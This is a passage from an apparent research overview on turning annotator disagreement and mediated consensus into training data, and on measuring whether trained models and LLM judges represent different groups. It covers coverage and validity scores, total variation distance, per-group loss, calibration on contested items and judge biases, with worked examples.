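### Putting a mediated result into training data

A developer can use the result of mediation in several forms, which give the model different amounts of guidance.

| Result | How it enters training | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed response | As an example to imitate, or as the winner in a comparison | Bakker and colleagues trained their statement-writing model on people's ratings of its statements |
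| A rule | As a principle in a constitution or a line in the guidelines | Huang and colleagues trained a chatbot on public principles; OpenAI revised its Spec |
| A rubric | As criteria for scoring new responses | CoVal tested crowd-written rubrics, but without discussion between participants |
| A decision with recorded dissent | As a label, together with the vote and both sides' reasons | Xu and colleagues propose it; Tamber and colleagues have trained on annotators' reasons |

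An agreed response is the easiest to use. If both sides accept the new reply to the grieving user, the developer can add it to the dataset as preferred to A, B and C. But that reply teaches the model little about other prompts. The model might learn to ask about faith whenever someone mentions a death, even when the user has already said they are an atheist.

The reasons behind a disagreement can help in writing a rule that covers other cases too. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ways of revising guidelines for labelling what tutors say to students. Six language models applied an early version to 6,595 remarks, and the researchers selected those on which the models strongly disagreed. In one condition, experts labelled these remarks and explained their choices, and a language model used their answers to revise the guidelines. In another, the experts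 answered general questions about where the boundaries between labels should lie. Models matched expert labels 64.9% of the time with the guidelines based on explained labels, 60.5% with the best version based on general questions, and 57.8% with guidelines the experts had revised themselves over six months of meetings.

The experts' reasons about concrete cases seem to have been more useful than their general answers. For preference data, this suggests asking annotators to explain particular choices before asking them to agree on a principle. However, the comparison measures how well language models follow the guidelines, and a model may follow text written by another model more easily. The disagreements were also between models, and earlier evidence suggests that models often disagree on different items than people do.

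Xu and colleagues borrow from the courts the idea of recording dissent alongside a decision. This is useful when the developer needs one answer but the minority has a reasonable argument, because later decisions can draw on the minority's reasons. For the grieving user, the record might contain the chosen reply, the 60–40 vote, the majority's concern about unwanted religion and the minority's concern about a cold response. If users later complain that the chatbot ignores their faith, the developer can find all the items where the minority predicted this and reconsider them together.

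Xu and colleagues don't test the idea, but Tamber and colleagues' training method shows how a model could learn from such a record. Each time their LLM judge compares two new answers, it is given the annotations for the same prompt, including the annotators' reasons. An ordinary reward model scores answers without them. They report that small models trained with the judge's reward followed human privacy norms better. A judge given a dissenting annotation could mark down a new answer for the fault the minority described, even if the answer the majority preferred had the same fault.

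Their data are a mild test of this, because they selected only pairs on which a majority of three language models agreed which response was better. On these pairs, annotators agreed with one another on 78% of preferences. On more divisive items, the judge would often receive two conflicting reasons and still have to return one score, and the developer would need to specify how much weight to give the dissent.

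### Conformity, vagueness and the mediator's influence

Annotators may give in because they are tired, outnumbered or eager to please, and the dataset would record a consensus that nobody believes in. Private first answers and written, anonymous exchanges reduce the pressure to agree, and both are cheap. Asking people again a week later, without showing them the discussion, would show which changes lasted. Developers should also keep the original judgements.

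The critics cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* worry that a system built to maximise agreement turns deliberation into a product. The easiest statement to agree on is often one that commits nobody to anything. Bakker and colleagues' experiment with omitted opinions partly answers this, since people noticed when a statement left their opinions out. But a text can reflect everyone's opinion and still be too vague to guide a chatbot. OpenAI gives an example from its own Spec, which says the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". Readers who interpret this differently can rank the same answers differently.

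Developers can test whether a rule is too vague by having each member of the group that agreed on it apply it alone to 20 new pairs of responses. If people who disagreed before the discussion now choose the same responses, the rule has resolved at least some of their disagreement. If they all endorse the rule but still choose as they did before, they agree only on its wording. The developer then has to return to the cases on which they differ or admit that the conflict remains.

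The mediator's leanings are the most difficult problem, because participants can't easily see them. A model that writes every draft determines which compromises people get to consider. Language models' ordinary answers lean towards secular and self-expressive values, and a mediator with the same leaning might never draft the statement that a religious minority would have proposed. Participants can object to a draft in their critiques, but they are less likely to notice a missing option. Letting participants write their own drafts would help, as would running the same opinions through two or three models. If the agreed text changes with the model, the mediator has influenced the outcome, and the developer should not present it as the group's view.

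Developers should try simple procedures before elaborate ones. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a benchmark in which complicated schemes where several language models deliberate did much worse than generating several answers and choosing the best. A developer could compare a full round of drafts and critiques with a single round in which a model writes five statements and the group votes. The extra steps are worthwhile only if people, including those in the minority, prefer the result.

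Mediation also costs too much to use on every item, and many disagreements don't need it. If some people like a short answer about necklaces and others a long one, discussion is unlikely to change their minds, and the chatbot can offer both. Discussion is most useful where annotators have misread the question, missed a fact or never seen an answer that both sides could accept. It is also useful for the few rules that must apply to everyone, such as when to refuse a request, because each rule affects a very large number of answers.

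## Testing whether the trained model represents people

Training can lose part of what the data contain, so a chatbot may fail to represent people even when its dataset is sound and the rule for handling disagreement is fair. The developer has to test the finished model against judgements it never trained on. The right test depends on whether the model should cover every reasonable view, follow a perspective that the user names, or express views in the same proportions as a population holds them.

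### A test for each aim

Wu and Bodhwani suggest two measures for a model that should cover every reasonable view. Coverage is the share of people's views that an answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people really hold. In the city deciding about car-free streets, an answer that includes a broad expansion and an expansion with exemptions, but not the present arrangement, has two-thirds coverage and 100% validity. If the model adds the missing view along with a ban on all private cars, which nobody in the city wants, coverage rises to 100% and validity falls to 75%. Without the validity score, a model could do well by listing every position it can produce.

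OvertonBench, a 60-question test, groups people by opinion and has an LLM judge predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well an answer represents each person. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change to the judge's instructions. Originally, the judge had to consider whether the answer as a whole would represent the person. Under the new instructions, it gives credit for including the person's view among others. Both approaches are reasonable, but developers can't compare scores between them.

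A neutral answer may include few of the views people hold. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a moderate negative correlation between OvertonBench scores and political neutrality. For example, the reply "Car-free streets are a complex issue, and people disagree about them" is neutral but contains none of the city's three views.

When a model is told to answer from a named perspective, its answers should move closer to that group's views, not just change. Suppose 30% of residents with limited mobility want a broad expansion. With no perspective named, the model's answers favour expansion 50% of the time, 20 points above the group's rate. When the prompt tells it to answer as someone with limited mobility, they favour expansion 5% of the time, 25 points below. The instruction moved the answers in the right direction but too far, so they now fit the group slightly worse. Wu and Bodhwani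 subtract the distance after steering from the distance before, which here gives 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. They also advise including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that produces a large difference there is reproducing a stereotype.

For a model that should match a population's shares, a common measure is again total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. If P(y) is the share of people who give answer y, and Q(y) is the share of the model's answers that are y, then

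TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If residents split 50–30–20 across three options and the model's answers split 60–30–10, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.

A model can be a small distance from the human answers and still leave out a minority view. If people split 70–20–10 across three answers, a model that answers 60–30–10 and one that answers 70–30–0 are both 0.1 away, but the second never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. Developers should check rare answers separately. They should also allow for sampling error in the human shares. On an evenly split question with two answers, a model that matches the population exactly will on average be about 0.08 away from a sample of 25 people.

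### Errors that cancel out

In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps the preferences of two equal groups. Total variation distance shows how large an error can stay hidden when this happens.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's prediction | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each group's distance is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. The overall distance is 0 because the model underestimates support for A in one group by as much as it overestimates it in the other. A model that ignored the groups and predicted 50% for both would also have an overall distance of 0, with a distance of 0.3 for each group. A developer who calculates only the overall distance can't tell either of these models from one that predicts both groups correctly. The example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often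 real models make such errors.

Averaging the groups' distances avoids this cancellation, but an average weighted by group size can still hide a small group's large distance. If one group makes up 90% of the population and has a distance of 0.05, and the remaining 10% have a distance of 0.60, the weighted average is only about 0.1. The developer should report every group's distance, with the number of people it is based on, and highlight the largest.

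### What a shared model costs a minority

A large distance doesn't show whether a better model was possible for the group. To find out, the developer can fit a second model to the group's own judgements, then test both models on judgements from the group that neither has seen. The group's loss is the shared model's error minus the second model's error.

Suppose a majority of 80% of the population prefers A to B 70% of the time, and a minority of 20% prefers A only 20% of the time. A shared model that predicts the overall rate of 60% has a distance of 0.10 from the majority and 0.40 from the minority. If a model fitted to the minority has a distance of 0.05, the minority's loss from sharing is the difference, 0.35. If the fitted model's distance is 0.35, the measured loss is only 0.05, perhaps because there is too little data to fit the group well. The developer can reduce that problem by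 fine-tuning the shared model on the group's judgements.

Li and colleagues used the harm ratings in PluriHarms to make a similar comparison for individuals. They used 100 of the 150 prompts to adapt the models and the other 50 to test their predictions. With no ratings, GPT-4.1 was wrong by 26 points on average on the 0–100 scale. Giving it the annotators' average ratings reduced the error only to 25 points, while giving it the person's own ratings reduced it to 20. GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4.1.

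Fitting the model to everyone instead of the individual lowered accuracy by nearly six points. Part of the difference may not reflect values, because some people give high ratings to everything and a model can learn that habit from their examples. To help separate values from rating habits, researchers could check whether personal ratings also help the model rank each person's prompts from least to most harmful.

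PluriHarms has other limits as a benchmark. All its annotators were based in the US, and all its prompts are in English. It contains no chatbot responses, and the researchers deliberately chose many borderline cases, so the benefit of personal ratings may be smaller in ordinary use. Few users would rate 100 prompts to get that benefit. An average over all annotators also doesn't show who loses most from a shared model.

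### Why accuracy against the majority label falls short

Suppose the same 60% of people prefer A on every item and the same 40% prefer B. A model that always chooses A has 100% accuracy against the majority label but never agrees with the 40%. A model that chooses A 60% of the time matches the population's shares but has only 60% accuracy. Accuracy against the majority label is a sensible score for facts and shared rules, but it can't show whether a model represents people, because the label contains no information about what the minority wanted.

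Scoring against a single best answer can also penalise responses that most people accept. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, answer C won on only 14 of the 107 prompts, but at least two of the three people who judged it found it acceptable on 73. A model that always gave C would score 13% if only the winning answer counted, and 68% if any answer accepted by most judges counted. Part of this gap may come from breaking ties, since 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer.

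Chance could explain the study's main result, that 79% of prompts had several answers with majority support. A stricter standard gives little more evidence of pluralism, since all three participants accepted more than one answer on 21% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The answers also varied less than planned. Chua and colleagues wanted one that agreed, one that disagreed and one that balanced the two, but on sensitive prompts the models sometimes produced similar, cautious answers. Participants who accepted two of these may have seen little difference between them. The study is more useful as a design for a test than as an estimate of how many valid answers Malaysians see.

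### Confidence on contested items

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 70% of the items where it is 70% confident. This definition is misleading when "right" means matching the majority. If people split 60–40 on each of 100 items, a model that gives the more popular answer a probability of 60% will match all 100 majority labels. By the usual measure, that model is underconfident by 40 points, while a model that gives the more popular answer 99% is almost perfectly calibrated.

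*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) proposes comparing the model's probabilities with the shares of people who gave each answer, item by item, using total variation distance. If people split 60–40 between two answers, a model that assigns 60% to the majority answer has a distance of 0, and one that assigns it 99% has a distance of 0.39. This requires several judgements per item, preferably many, because three people can't split 60–40.

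*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined confidence on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model that predates today's chatbots, and tested them on 1,892 posts. The last column below shows errors on posts where annotators disagreed only over whether they were hateful or offensive.

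| Training | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| One output per annotator, then averaged | 83% | 55% | 50% |

The model trained on majority labels was fairly confident even when it was wrong about a contested post. Its overall accuracy of 69% does not show this. Soft labels made the model less confident without making it more accurate. None of the three training methods fixed the problem, so Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change how people annotate the posts.

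That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The test scores each model against the majority of three annotators, which falls on the less popular side of a 60–40 split about 35% of the time, so even a model that predicted the population's views perfectly would lose accuracy on split posts. It would also look overconfident when marked wrong, because it would assign 60% probability to a label that only one of the three annotators had chosen. A fairer test would measure confidence on all contested posts, with many more judgements of each. The study also covers only one dataset and one older family of classifiers. Muhumuza and colleagues present the extension to reward models and chatbots as a hypothesis.

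### LLM judges pick winners where people split

Testing with people is slow, so developers often have an LLM judge compare models' answers instead. Zhang and colleagues measured how often such a judge picks a winner when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, it picked one for 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it picked one somewhat less often when annotators disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

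The judge also favoured certain kinds of answer:

- When annotators split over an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.
- When both answers were refusals, one that plainly said the model could not comply lost 71% of its comparisons with refusals that did not. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of theirs.
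- On ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several interpretations scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, while those that asked the user to clarify scored 6.94.

Some of this may match the annotators' own preferences, since a majority can favour compliance even on a pair that divides them. But if a developer has decided that the chatbot should refuse whenever a sizeable minority objects, or ask for clarification when a request is unclear, the chatbot will lose points for following that policy.

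The researchers then used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark based on real requests. In all 21 cases that involved a choice between complying and refusing, the benchmark's judge preferred compliance. Six other cases included a response that asked a clarifying question, and the judge preferred a different response in five of them. These numbers are small, but the results are consistent with those of the larger tests. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. A developer testing representation should keep them and collect people's votes.

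LLM judges give some indication of where people disagree. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports that models allowed to answer "hard to say" were less certain on questions that split human annotators. A developer could therefore run several models, let them answer "hard to say" and send the contested items to people. The developer would first need to test this on its own data, because Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost no overlap between the preference items that divided students and those that divided small models. Even if the models find the right items, their votes may not split in the same proportions as people's.

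A reasoning model isn't necessarily better at predicting where annotators will disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested 60 set-ups on three tasks. Models predicted disagreement worse when they used the kind of reasoning learned from problems with checkable answers, although prompting ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their predictions.

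### Choosing a judge with the wrong test

Developers usually validate a judge model by measuring how often it matches a human label. This can favour the wrong judge when several answers are reasonable. Suppose every annotator thinks a comment could reasonably be labelled either "toxic" or "not toxic", but 80% choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. One judge rates both labels as reasonable but outputs "toxic" when it must pick one. Another rates only "not toxic" as reasonable. The second judge matches the majority label, although the first one's ratings match the annotators' view that both labels are reasonable.

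*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. This result comes from a single dataset, and the gap may be smaller on others. Evaluators can address the problem by asking both people and judges to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option with a clear meaning.

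### How much the annotator pool changes the result

A test against people's judgements also depends on which people the developer hires. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared MultiPref's crowdworkers with its experts on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers gave the same label and so did the two experts. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet on the full dataset, both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six models that wrote the answers. On MT-Bench, another benchmark, its creators and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of items but also ranked the models identically.

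The identical rankings are weak evidence that the pool doesn't matter. Switching pools changed the models' win rates by about two percentage points, too little to reorder six models that were mostly further apart. Jha estimates how likely the same change is to alter at least one model's rank on larger leaderboards.

| Models on the leaderboard | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
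| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | More than 99.9% |

These estimates assume that the models are evenly spread over the same range of win rates and that each one's change is independent. With only six models to check this on, the exact percentages are uncertain.

The differences on single items don't show that experts and crowdworkers have different tastes. With two annotators per pool, Jha couldn't measure how often two pairs of people from the same pool would disagree. If every annotator in both pools had an 80% chance of choosing the more popular answer, two unanimous pairs would still choose opposite winners about 11% of the time. The changes in win rates are better evidence of a real difference, because each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons and chance differences should mostly cancel. Either way, a stable leaderboard doesn't prove that the individual labels used to train a reward model or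 validate a judge are stable.

Jha also tested three LLM judges, all of which agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. A claim that a judge agrees with people 75% of the time should therefore specify which people. Answer order and reply format had larger effects. The judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the answers. When Jha changed only one judge's required reply format, it gave the same verdict on just 47% of items. Developers should run every comparison in both orders and report the reply format.

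### Accepting or rejecting a dataset

A developer can correct some faults in a dataset after collection, for example by reweighting a lopsided sample or gathering more votes on contested items. Training can't repair other faults, such as deleted individual votes or candidate responses that omit a view that matters to the target population. These faults are grounds for rejecting a dataset meant to represent people.

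| Sign of failure | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Very high agreement on matters of taste or values | Strict guidelines, or removal of dissenting votes | Read the guidelines and ask for the original votes, with the number removed at each step |
| The model never gives an answer that some people want | No candidate response contained it | Ask people what they want before showing them any answers, then look for it among the candidates |
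| The model matches the population, but one group rates it badly | Errors that cancel out, or an average that a large group dominates | Measure each group's distance and its loss compared with a model fitted to it |
| Reward gaps are as wide on contested pairs as on agreed ones | Majority labels, or too few data to learn which prompts divide people | Collect many votes on a sample of pairs and compare the predicted shares with the real ones |
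| Naming a group changes answers even where groups agree | Stereotypes in place of data from real members | Compare the steered answers with those of people in the group |
| Annotators often contradict their own earlier answers | Weak preferences, fatigue or an unclear question | Repeat items, swap the order of responses and ask for reasons |
| A quality filter moves many labels in the same direction | The filter removes a point of view along with errors | Remove the same number of annotators at random, compare the results and read the excluded judgements |
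| New annotators give different labels | Too few judgements per item, or a different population | Recruit one new group from the original pool and another from elsewhere |
| An LLM judge rates the model highly but people do not | Bias towards a position, a format or compliance | Run both orders, vary the format and compare the verdicts with people's votes on contested items |
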